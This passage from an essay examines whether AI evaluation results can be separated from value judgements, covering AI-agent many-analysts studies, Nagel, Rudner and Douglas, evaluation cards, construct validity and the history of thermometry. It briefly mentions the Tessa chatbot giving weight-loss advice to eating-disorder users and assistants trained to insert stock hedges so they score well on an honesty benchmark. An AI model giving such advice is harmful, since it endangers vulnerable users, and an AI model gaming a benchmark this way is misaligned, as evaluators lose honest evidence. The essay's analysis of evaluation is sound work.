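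*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how easily a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion through the choice of model and prompt. It treats the conclusions drawn from a set of reference labels as correct. When the researcher could choose any of the models and prompts tested, at least one combination gave a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and at least one gave a correct conclusion in 98.9%. With only the top models, the figures were 66.5% and 95.1%. In most cases, therefore, a researcher with a preferred answer could have found a combination that supported it.

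With enough combinations to try, even rare errors become easy to find, so these figures don't mean that an honest researcher would be wrong 96.3% or even 66.5% of the time. If each of 50 combinations independently had a 5% chance of giving a wrong conclusion, at least one would do so 92% of the time. The figures are still a good reason to distrust a result that rests on a single unexplained choice of model and prompt, and they show that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it.

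### AI agents as the analysts

Many-analysts studies take months and need scores of volunteers, but AI agents can write and run an analysis in under an hour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) considers whether agents would converge on one best analysis. In a pilot study, 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code independently tested six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market, using ten years of trading data on one fund. The copies disagreed much as human teams do.

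*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a similar design with agents built on four different models. Each agent chose its own methods and had to state whether the data supported the hypothesis. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the spread in results was comparable to that in human studies, and the organisers could shift it by changing the agents' underlying model or persona, even among the 86% of reports that an AI reviewer judged sound.

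The organisers also sorted the agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, but about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. In one case, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. A list of the obvious choices was also incomplete for the human teams in the immigration study.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing prior beliefs on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried different kinds of analysis. Whether people do the same is less clear. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* also describes research in which opponents and supporters of immigration tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

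Agents make it easy to try many analyses, but the spread depends on how the organisers set up the agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used a temperature of 1.0 to get more varied analyses, a variety that a deterministic agent would have hidden. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that six models' analyses could differ even between runs with identical settings. It recommends running each task many times on models from at least two companies.

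### Which analyses belong in the set

An evaluator comparing assistants A and B can include or omit formatting, include or omit "says when unsure", and either average the scores or count the behaviours on which each assistant scores higher. A small multiverse analysis runs all eight combinations of these choices.

| Behaviours counted | Higher average score | More behaviours won |
|---|---|---|
| All five | B | A |
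| All except format | B | Tie |
| All except "says when unsure" | A | A |
| All except both | A | A |

A wins five of the eight, B wins two, and one is a tie. The table also shows that B wins only if the evaluator counts "says when unsure" and averages the scores, so two people who disagree about B can focus on those two choices. Formatting never turns a win for one assistant into a win for the other. An evaluator with more resources could also vary the harness and the token limit.

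If the same assistant had come first in every cell, the result would not have depended on these choices. This always happens when one assistant leads on every behaviour. Such a result gives people who disagree about the choices a reason to accept the same conclusion.

But someone who thinks a good assistant must admit doubt would delete the last two rows, which leaves two wins for B, one for A and a tie. So the count of five to two is not evidence that A is better. Running more combinations can't settle whether those rows belong in the table.

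A many-analysts study leaves the choice of analyses to its participants, but the organisers decide whom to recruit, and analysts often use methods they already know. In the epidemiology study, the only two analysts who used one kind of model worked at the same institute. Committing to a single analysis in advance doesn't prevent disagreement, since the teams in the immigration study had all submitted plans and still disagreed.

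Analysts sometimes have good reasons to exclude an analysis. The sociologists who reanalysed the red-card data chose not to adjust for goals scored, because a player who has been sent off has less time to score. Other analysts can check this argument about football, and it justifies excluding models that make the adjustment, whatever their results. The sociologists had no equally strong argument about adjusting for clubs, so they kept models with and without that adjustment.

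## Whether a measurement can be reported without a judgement

Someone who thinks the evaluator counted the wrong behaviours can still agree that assistant B averages 83 on those five. Defenders of the separation claim rely on this kind of agreement. If people can accept that B scores 83 by these criteria without accepting the criteria, they can at least agree on the measurement while disagreeing about what makes a good assistant.

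### Meeting a standard and approving of it

Ernest Nagel gave a classic defence of this view in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He pointed out that people use "value judgement" for two things. A vet who concludes from an animal's low red blood cell count that it is anaemic makes what Nagel called a characterising judgement, an estimate of how far the animal fits a standard. A vet who adds that anaemia is a bad condition makes an appraising judgement.

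Characterising an animal as anaemic can be difficult, because the normal number of red cells varies with age and altitude, and the vet has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. But a vet can do this without any view on whether anaemia is bad, whereas nobody can consistently regret that an animal is anaemic without first judging that it is.

J. O. Urmson had made a similar point about apples in *On Grading* (1950). Once people accept the criteria for a grade, whether a particular apple meets them is a factual question. Under the US Department of Agriculture's *Apple Grades & Standards*, "U.S. Extra Fancy" apples must be mature but not overripe, clean, "fairly well formed", and free from decay, broken skins and many other defects. A cook who prefers misshapen apples for their flavour can agree with an inspector that an apple is Extra Fancy and still not want it. "Fairly well formed"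 is open-textured, so inspectors may disagree about whether a particular apple qualifies while accepting that shape counts towards the grade.

On this view, B's 83 is like an apple's grade. A critic who finds formatting trivial can accept the figure, just as the cook accepts the label. Nagel extended the point to statements about means and ends. Economists may never agree on whether a society should guarantee everyone security from want, but with enough evidence they could agree that pure competition won't provide it. Similarly, people who disagree about the value of admitting doubt can agree that B has the higher average if admitting doubt counts as much as each of the other four behaviours.

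Nagel also answered an early version of the selection objection, the claim that social science couldn't be neutral because researchers choose topics according to their values. He replied that physiologists do the same. A physiologist may study how bodies keep a constant temperature because the question interests her, but her interest doesn't affect whether the evidence supports her conclusion.

This reply works for a single behaviour, since A's score of 95 for declining harmful requests stays the same whatever else the evaluator tests. It doesn't work for the average, which depends on the behaviours the evaluator chooses. B's average changes if the evaluator leaves out "says when unsure", whereas the physiologist's finding about temperature would be the same if she had ignored digestion.

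### How sure is sure enough

Values are harder to keep out of a conclusion than out of a score. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, because evidence never completely proves the hypotheses they accept or reject. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

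Nagel works through a medical example. A laboratory gives a new batch of medicine to 100 guinea pigs, and three fall gravely ill. The batch may be toxic, or those three animals may have been unusual. To put numbers on the problem, suppose that 1% of guinea pigs fall ill on a harmless batch and 5% on a toxic one. The laboratory can then choose among rules such as these:

| Destroy the batch if | Harmless batches destroyed | Toxic batches sold |
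|---|---|---|
| 1 or more animals fall ill | 63% | 0.6% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 26% |

With three sick animals, the laboratory destroys the batch if its limit is three and sells it if its limit is four. Nagel imagines an experimenter who cares more about lives than money and will let through at most one toxic batch in a hundred. On these figures, she would have to destroy any batch that made even one animal ill, including 63% of the harmless batches. She can calculate how often each limit would let through toxic batches and destroy harmless ones, but she still has to decide which error rates to accept.

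The trade-off is simpler when someone already has a probability and must either act or not. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting costs *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and *p* is too low to act. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 and *p* is high enough to act. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore make opposite decisions because they weigh the errors differently.

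Nagel accepted this reasoning but doubted that it applied to all research. A sociologist who estimates how often marriages are childless may have nothing at stake beyond getting the answer right. *A Historical Perspective on Values* (Franco, 2024) describes a related reply by Isaac Levi, who in 1960 distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for a practical purpose. Both replies apply less well to AI safety tests, because developers and governments want the results mainly to decide what to do.

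Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it, and leave each decision to whoever has to make it. The same finding can inform many decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. A result about a drug may matter to a children's hospital and to a cattle farmer, and no single threshold for accepting it would suit both.

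However, calculating the probability that a batch is toxic requires a starting probability as well as the experimental result. In the guinea-pig example, exactly three sick animals are about 2.3 times as likely with a toxic batch as with a harmless one. If past records show that one batch in 20 is toxic, this result raises the probability from 5% to about 11%. That is enough to act on if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad. If half of all batches were toxic, the same result would give a probability of about 70%. A laboratory without records could report the ratio of 2.3 and let readers use their own starting probability.

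Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 11% accepts the hypothesis that it is 11%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. This is the weaker part of his case, because a person can be 11% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about that number, and a scientist who distrusts the number can report a range.

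Heather Douglas made a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Long before scientists have a probability to report, they make choices that could turn out to be wrong. In one of her cases, a study of the effects of dioxin on rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist most worried about missing a cause of cancer has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour, while one most worried about needless regulation has a reason not to. The count then goes into the calculation, and people who read only the final probability can't undo the pathologist's choice. In the guinea-pig test, somebody has to decide whether a listless fourth animal counts as gravely ill. If it does, the batch fails even with a limit of four.

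Douglas allows values an indirect role in deciding how much evidence to demand, but not a direct role as reasons for believing a result. Elliott (2011) finds at least three versions of this distinction: a point of logic, a difference between attitudes to a claim, and a difference between kinds of consequences. He concludes that at least some of them could form part of an ideal for scientists. The ideal would be hard to enforce, because a cautious pathologist and one who simply wants dioxin banned may report the same count.

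Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) replies to arguments like Douglas's. He thinks scientists can hedge a claim until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. A pathologist can report the clear tumours and the borderline slides separately, and the laboratory can report that three or four animals fell ill. Somebody still has to decide which slides are clear, but people with very different values would mostly draw that line in the same place. However, a hedged claim may be too vague to use. A regulator whose threshold is 10% learns little from hearing that the probability lies between 5% and 60%.

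Rudner's argument hardly applies to a score that anyone can recompute. Given the stored grades, B's average is almost certainly 83, so how serious a mistake would be makes no practical difference. The argument applies more to the grades themselves when answers are borderline, although graders can often express uncertainty instead of committing to a grade. It applies most strongly to a conclusion such as "this model is safe to release", because a company has to either release the model or hold it back.

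METR made a judgement under this kind of uncertainty in June 2026. Its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were very different, but it still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. By publishing all three estimates, METR did part of what Jeffrey recommended. But to apply the threshold rule, readers need the probability that the model is far more capable than its predecessors, not a time horizon.

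Suppose a reader put that probability at 10% and thought that missing such a model would be 20 times as bad as delaying an ordinary one. The reader would want a delay, because delaying is the better choice whenever the probability is above about 5%. If the reader thought the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the reader would not want a delay. METR also had benchmark scores from OpenAI, so it was better able than most readers to estimate the probability. That is a good reason for an evaluator to report a conclusion as well as the figures, and ideally to say how likely the conclusion is to be wrong.

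### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Nagel's distinction is harder to apply to words such as "cruel". He quotes the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who objected that a social scientist without value judgements could describe what guards did in a concentration camp but could not call it cruel. Readers would see the cruelty anyway, and the supposedly neutral report would become a bitter satire. Nagel answered that "cruel" usually both characterises and appraises, and that a writer can in principle separate the two, though it may be inconvenient. Natural scientists use such words too. A physicist who calls a pump inefficient both describes it and finds fault with it.

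Bernard Williams called such concepts thick in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Words like "treacherous" and "brave" apply only to certain kinds of conduct, and they normally give people a reason to do something or avoid it. Putnam argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that nobody can split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate attitude. If the neutral part of "cruel" were "causes great suffering", it would cover surgeons who operated before anaesthetics, who were not normally cruel, and miss cruelty that causes no obvious pain. A writer could add conditions, but would have to understand what is bad about cruelty to choose them.

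The word "harmful", which names one of the five behaviours, raises the same difficulty. Defining a harmful request as one whose answer could contribute to an injury would include questions about how to ski, and defining it as one whose answer could cause distress would include requests for an honest medical prognosis. Most evaluators would exclude both because they see nothing wrong with answering them, which is a value judgement about the answers.

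The philosopher John Dupré discusses the sentence "The United States is a violent country". A sociologist could base it on murders per head and reported domestic violence, yet some listeners would hear a criticism. The statistics themselves are factual, but somebody chose them to represent violence. Including police shootings or deaths in war could change how countries rank, and people's views about which killings are justified might affect whether they want to include these deaths.

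An evaluator can avoid part of the difficulty by stipulating a definition. Franco recounts that the philosopher Herbert Feigl thought value judgements could become factual if people defined their terms empirically. Feigl compared this to the use of "healthy" in medicine. No test can show that such a definition is the right one, and other definitions remain possible.

Stipulation is enough to support a modest version of the separation claim. Putnam's argument does not affect the sentence "B declined 85 of the 100 requests on this list", which people can accept even if they think the list is badly chosen. The difficulty returns if the evaluator calls the result a harm score, because readers will then take a low score as a criticism of the assistant, even if they would not have objected to its answers.

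The modest version also doesn't require any particular theory of what values are. In a paper on metaethics, Franco argues that Nagel, Feigl and Carl Hempel defended the neutrality of science with assumptions close to emotivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. But someone who thinks some value judgements are true can still distinguish the claim that an apple is Extra Fancy from the claim that Extra Fancy apples are the best to eat.

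### Claims that depend on a value-laden definition

Anna Alexandrova's *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) calls a scientific claim mixed if it states an empirical relation but the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Having children raises well-being" is one example. Suppose surveys found that parents enjoyed their days less than other adults but were more satisfied with their lives as a whole. The claim would then be false if well-being is enjoyment and true if it is satisfaction. Surveying more parents would make both findings more precise, but researchers would still need a view on what makes a life go well to decide which finding was about well-being.

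Nagel's example of anaemia is easier because doctors largely agree on how few red cells are too few, so they can use the standard without debating its purpose again. There is no comparable agreement about well-being or about what makes an AI model safe.

Stating the definition restores the separation, but only for a narrower claim. "Parents are more satisfied with their lives" is not mixed, and someone who thinks well-being is enjoyment can accept it. But a government deciding on parental leave wants to know whether the policy makes people's lives better, so somebody has to argue that satisfaction is the right thing to measure. If the researchers leave out that argument and call their measure "well-being", many readers will assume that they measured the right thing.

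Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep mixed claims and make them more carefully. She gives them three rules:

1. Find the value judgements hidden in the measure.
2. Check whether those judgements are controversial.
3. If they are, consult the people concerned instead of letting scientists decide alone.

An evaluator could apply these rules to "declines harmful requests". A review of the test questions might show that some requests listed as harmful are about safer drug use. Addiction doctors and parents might disagree about whether an assistant should answer these requests. The evaluator would then include both groups, and people who use drugs, in the decision.

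These rules require more than disclosure, since an evaluator who published a definition without letting anyone dispute it would break the third. Someone still has to decide whom to consult, and the people consulted may disagree, in which case the evaluator could report a score for each definition. On Alexandrova's account, a mixed claim is objective when its values have withstood open examination, even though it still contains them. A defender of separation wants a stronger standard, but that standard applies only to claims like "B scores 83 by these criteria", and people often act on mixed claims.

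Another option is to describe a model's values without ranking them. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares a language model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey with the answers people gave in different countries. One question asks whether they would object to having homosexual neighbours. The model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands'. People with opposite views of homosexuality can accept this result.

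But even a descriptive result depends on how the evaluator words the question. PaLM, an early Google model, gave different answers when asked how important religion was in the respondent's life and when asked how unimportant it was. Johnson argues more generally that evaluations help shape what they appear only to observe. A description is also not advice, so a Dutch company choosing a model would still have to decide whether closeness to Dutch opinion was an advantage.

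### Whether readers see the conditions

"B scores 83 by these criteria" is neutral only for readers who know the criteria. Rudner thought scientific objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Nagel agreed that researchers should state their values, but thought that this "verges on being a counsel of perfection" because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. This problem also arose in the immigration study, where the organisers' long list of choices left most of the variation unexplained. Nagel put more trust in criticism from researchers with different commitments.

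Several groups have designed documents to keep a score and its conditions together. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about a benchmark, a test run and a model into one record. The record flags missing settings, shows how complete the documentation is, and separates scores reported by the model's developer from those reported by outsiders. It also marks results that may not be comparable because the set-ups differed. Researchers and policy staff see different versions of the record.

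Each score is given with a five-level path, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. In "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, the 0.994 is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. A reader who wants to know about general mathematical ability can see from the path how narrow the evidence is.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, so readers of most published scores couldn't look up all the conditions. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. In 98.2% of cases, only one organisation had reported a given model's score on a given benchmark. Where several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers'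 5% threshold about half the time.

The cards record only what evaluators are likely to publish, and leave details such as pilot runs and changes made during a test to other documents. This keeps the work manageable. The system also collects much of the information automatically, because evaluators have seldom used forms they must fill in by hand. But the cards may omit some of the rejected options a critic would most want to know about.

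In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) focus on what a score means. Their card, designed for tests of social abilities such as empathy, sets out the theory that defines the ability, which parts of it the test covers, how the tasks represent those parts, how the scoring works, and what readers should not infer from the result. Users don't have to agree on a theory.

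Many tests of empathy check whether a model recognises that someone is sad or replies in a matching tone. Psychologists distinguish between recognising an emotion, being motivated to help, and becoming distressed oneself. These tests might therefore give the same score to a model that calmly supports a desperate user and one that echoes the user's despair. A helpline could learn from a card that the test covered only recognition. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues begin with Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice about losing weight. The case shows why the distinction matters, but not that a card would have changed the decision to use the chatbot.

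There is little evidence about whether people read such documents. The closest comes from model cards, in which developers describe their models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations and evaluation were among the least often filled in. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately. This may be because people read the new cards, or because the cards made the models look better maintained. Downloads don't measure whether anyone used a card to interpret a score. There is also evidence that readers overlook labels, as many news reports did with ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

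In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft welcome transparency but argue that it isn't enough. Benchmark scores affect which models developers build and which ones companies buy, and a few well-funded institutions create the most influential benchmarks. Anyone can publish a rival, but few rivals become standards, and researchers who ignore the accepted benchmarks risk having their work overlooked. Branford and Kraft describe the public as powerless in the sense that people's practical decisions depend on evaluations they can't meaningfully challenge, check or reinterpret.

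Fuller disclosure would have helped in some of their examples. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, but the two organizations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. Readers who had known about the partnership could have treated o3's score more cautiously.

Disclosure would do much less about another of Branford and Kraft's examples. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and this is already obvious. Training data from other regions and languages costs money to collect and does little to raise a score on such a benchmark, so developers have less reason to collect it, even if every benchmark has a complete card. Branford and Kraft argue from cases and from a philosophical theory of oppression, so they don't establish how large the effect is, but the mechanism is plausible.

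One reply is that people can criticise and improve a criterion once somebody has stated it. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, argue that having many possible measures does not make measurement inherently subjective. They say researchers should state what a measure is for and check it against explicit, observable criteria, while the aims stay open to scientific debate. They compare the situation with economics in the 1990s, when cheap computing let researchers run thousands of versions of an analysis and the field responded with higher standards of evidence.

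AI models now make it easy to draft rival definitions of a concept such as trust. Dell and Rambachan see this as an opportunity, because a researcher with many candidates has to say how they differ. They also stress that a model can't identify which definition answers the research question.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that a stated criterion is only somebody's opinion expressed as a number. A critic can identify the faulty part and propose a replacement, as researchers did when they built tests of over-refusal. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about power, because a speaker of Yoruba with a better test of Yoruba can't make the large developers train for it, whereas an economist with a better measure of trust can use it in her own work. Branford and Kraft want regulators to support local, repeated evaluations in which the people affected can contest the decisions. Those people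 would also need to see the criteria in writing before they could identify faults in them.

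## Whether evidence can settle the choice of criteria

A critic who thinks an evaluator chose the wrong criteria needs a reason to prefer others. If no such reason were possible, every choice of criteria would be arbitrary, and the selection objection would be at its strongest. Temperature is a useful case because scientists had to choose how to measure it long before they could check that choice independently.

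### Thermometers that disagree

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Three thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water can each be marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, with equal degrees in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, according to figures from the book given in NYU lecture notes also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

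To find out which reading is right, we would need the law that connects temperature with the height of the liquid, *X* = *f*(*Y*), where *X* is the temperature and *Y* is the height. We can observe *Y*, but to discover *f* by experiment we would also need to know *X*, and that requires an already verified thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

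Even the two fixed points took work to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the eighteenth-century natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure gave a steadier reference than boiling water.

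De Luc also tried to do without the missing law by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should end up halfway between, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. In the mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was cooler. Nobody could decide between these theories without a thermometer they trusted.

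### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a type that failed this test could not show the true temperature. To test for agreement, he compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and air thermometers that held air at different densities.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
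|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.4 | 149.8 | 0.6 |
| 250°C | 253.0 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350°C | 360.5 | 354.0 | 6.5 |

The mercury thermometers agreed at 100°C, where Regnault had set them to agree, but their readings diverged at higher temperatures. Two air thermometers, one starting at about three quarters of the other's pressure, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

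He could do this without a theory of heat, by assuming only that a body has one temperature at a time. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value. No experiment could prove it, but anyone who gave it up would no longer be treating temperature as a quantity.

Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer but can't prove that one is right, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. At about 320°C, a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer. If thermometers of each type had agreed among themselves, Regnault could not have used the test to choose between the two types. Granados Mateo adds that one could always think of something else to vary, so scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to proceed.

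Although Regnault had rejected mercury thermometers for another purpose, he used them inside his air thermometers to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. They were good enough for this because the tubes held little air and because mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures.

### How theory corrected the instruments

In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. His definition uses an imaginary engine with no friction or wasted heat. If the engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at one temperature and gives out heat *Q*₂ at a lower one, then

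*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

A reversible engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300 works between temperatures in the ratio 4 to 3, counted from absolute zero. Nobody can build such an engine, but theory implied that an ideal-gas thermometer would give the same scale, and that one could calculate how far a real gas departs from an ideal one.

Thomson and James Joule did this by forcing gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, while a real gas generally cools a little. From the cooling they calculated that the air thermometer, Regnault's preferred instrument, was wrong by about 0.4 degrees at 300°C, as another part of the NYU notes shows. Regnault's test could not have revealed this error.

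To calculate the correction, Joule and Thomson needed temperatures, and they had only uncorrected thermometers. They could still use those readings, despite the circularity, because the error shrinks each time the calculation is repeated. Suppose the correction is 0.4 degrees at 300°C and grows in proportion to the temperature. Using 300 when the true value is 300.4 makes the correction wrong by only about 0.0005 degrees. The corrected readings then give a better correction. Chang calls this procedure epistemic iteration. It would have failed if the corrections had grown from one round to the next, or if different gases had settled on different scales, and scientists would then have had evidence against the theory or the instruments.

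They also compared instruments that worked in different ways. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses two joined metals to turn a temperature difference into a voltage. All of them gave a freezing point for mercury of around −40°C. The expansion of alcohol and the voltage of a thermocouple have different sources of error, so they are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. Something similar happened with furnaces, whose heat the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured by how much pieces of clay shrank. In a passage that NYU quotes, Chang judges that the standards Wedgwood's critics preferred were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

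People therefore chose the standard for temperature, but they had good reasons. Water, for example, shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C and then expands. A water thermometer gives nearly the same reading at 2°C and 6°C, yet heat flows from the warmer body to the cooler one when they touch. Someone who defined temperature by the water thermometer would have to say that heat flows between bodies of equal temperature. The definition would be consistent but almost useless for predicting anything else.

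### Three ways to validate a test

Psychologists face De Luc's difficulty when they measure anxiety or intelligence. Some tests can be checked against an outside criterion. An airline, for example, can compare applicants' scores on a pilot test with their later flying records, a kind of study that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call criterion-oriented. For anxiety, there is no single record to compare scores with. Their paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposes validating a test of such a property by its place in a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations between the property, various tests of it, and other things people can observe.

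An evaluator might use "says when unsure" as a test of whether an assistant is honest about its uncertainty. A network for that property could predict that assistants with high scores make fewer confident false statements when they write long reports. If they make just as many as assistants with low scores, the prediction has failed, but the fault may lie outside the benchmark, perhaps in the theory that links its scores to false statements in reports. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment can only count against a group of hypotheses as a whole.

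Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists rarely follow the proposal and test their measures against such networks, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

*Validity* describes the accounts of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which researchers validate an interpretation or use of test scores rather than the test itself. Kane asks researchers to set out each step from the answers to the final claim and find evidence for each one. Messick includes the social consequences of using the test. For example, law firms might buy assistants based on their "says when unsure" scores, expecting a high score to mean fewer invented court cases. If they are right, firms with high-scoring assistants will file fewer false citations. But developers might respond by training assistants to add "I may be wrong" to every paragraph. If scores then rose and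 the false citations continued, this use of the benchmark would no longer be valid, even though its questions had not changed.

Borsboom's stricter standard requires the property itself to cause the scores, so changing the property should change the scores. If a developer makes an assistant better at recognising its own likely mistakes, and the assistant tells users about them, its score should rise. It counts against the benchmark if the score stays flat, or if it rises just as much when the developer teaches the assistant only the stock phrase.

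A benchmark can pass one of these tests and fail another. Larger models might both admit doubt more often and invent fewer legal cases because they are better at most things. The score would then predict false citations well enough to satisfy a law firm, even though honesty played no part in causing the correlation.

Correlations alone can't rule this out. *Validity* gives the example of four test items, two for each of two abilities, whose scores all rise and fall together. The two abilities may merely be related, or one general ability may affect all four items while something more specific affects each pair. Both accounts can imply the same correlations, so more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

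### Abilities and model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes up this problem for AI models. Psychologists usually use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many tests. Language models with more parameters tend to do better on almost everything, and Kearns suspects that the "general ability" earlier researchers found with this method was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, which a developer can look up.

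The model Kearns proposes therefore includes size as a cause of the abilities:

ability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The weight *w* measures how strongly an ability grows with size, and the loading measures how strongly a task depends on that ability. Before fitting the model, Kearns converts the scores to a scale that accounts for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 0 and 100%.

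The data cover 4,395 models and 19 tasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps.

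It is less clear that adding size produced this change, because a version with the converted scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). That version also fitted the scores slightly better on the usual measures, although two indices that penalise complexity favoured the version with size.

Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task that was not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, the procedure estimated abilities from the other 18, learned how those abilities related to the lower 80% of scores on the remaining task, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The new model did better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error between the two was not statistically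 significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

This is the right sort of test, because the predictions could have failed. But the evidence is much less varied than Pouillet's. Every task was multiple choice and came from one collection, and none concerned safety. The comparison of 56 benchmarks suggested that benchmarks may agree because they share a format. Kearns also makes no claim about causes, so the results would not satisfy Borsboom.

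### Varying the supposed causes

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) object to any inference of abilities from patterns of scores. In many models that make this inference, a task counts as difficult because AI systems fail it, and a system counts as able because it passes tasks that others fail. Adding stronger systems to the sample can then change the ability estimate for an older system that has not changed.

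They compare a benchmark to a bad way of measuring the temperature of tea. Somebody with no theory of heat dips eight things into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the person records the temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the figure also depends on which eight things the person happened to use.

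Voudouris and colleagues argue that abilities are dispositions, like fragility. A glass is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure its fragility, one varies the force and records when it breaks. They want evaluators to do the same with AI systems, in four steps:

1. Say exactly which system they are testing, for example a bare model or a product with filters.
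2. Propose which features of a situation cause the behaviour.
3. Measure those features without looking at how the system performs.
4. Vary them and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a sum requires. Two models might each score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of problems of each length from one to ten steps. One solves every problem of up to six steps and none that are longer, while the other solves 60% at every length. The benchmark average doesn't distinguish them, but a user with three-step problems should prefer the first.

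Voudouris and colleagues treat tendencies in the same way, but with incentives as the features instead of difficulties. To test honesty under pressure, for example, an evaluator would vary how well the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems, and whether there are signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. They also hope to learn about dangerous behaviour from safe tests, much as engineers estimate the breaking point of a beam without breaking it.

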